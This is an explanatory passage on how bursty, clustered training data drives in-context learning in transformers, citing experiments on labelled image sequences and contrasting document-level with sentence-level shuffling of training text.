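Research on smaller, artificial datasets helps explain why putting related text in one window can be useful. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) tested whether this ability depends on "bursty" data, in which the same kind of item appears several times in one sequence.

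In these experiments, a model received a series of labelled images and had to label another. If an image of the same class had appeared earlier in the sequence, the model could reuse that image's label. Otherwise, it had to rely on what it had learned in earlier training. Bursty sequences encouraged the model to use labels from the sequence. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that this ability can disappear as training continues.

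*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) compares different amounts of clustering. In one version, three of the eight examples shared a class with the image the model had to label, while in another, all the examples came from different classes. More clustering improved in-context learning and slowed the learning of fixed labels early in training, although the models eventually learned those labels equally well.

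Ordinary documents already contain this kind of clustering. An article about a flood may name the same river or official many times, and shuffling whole documents leaves these repetitions in place. Shuffling individual sentences, as in the One Billion Word Benchmark, removes most of the repetitions from the model's context.
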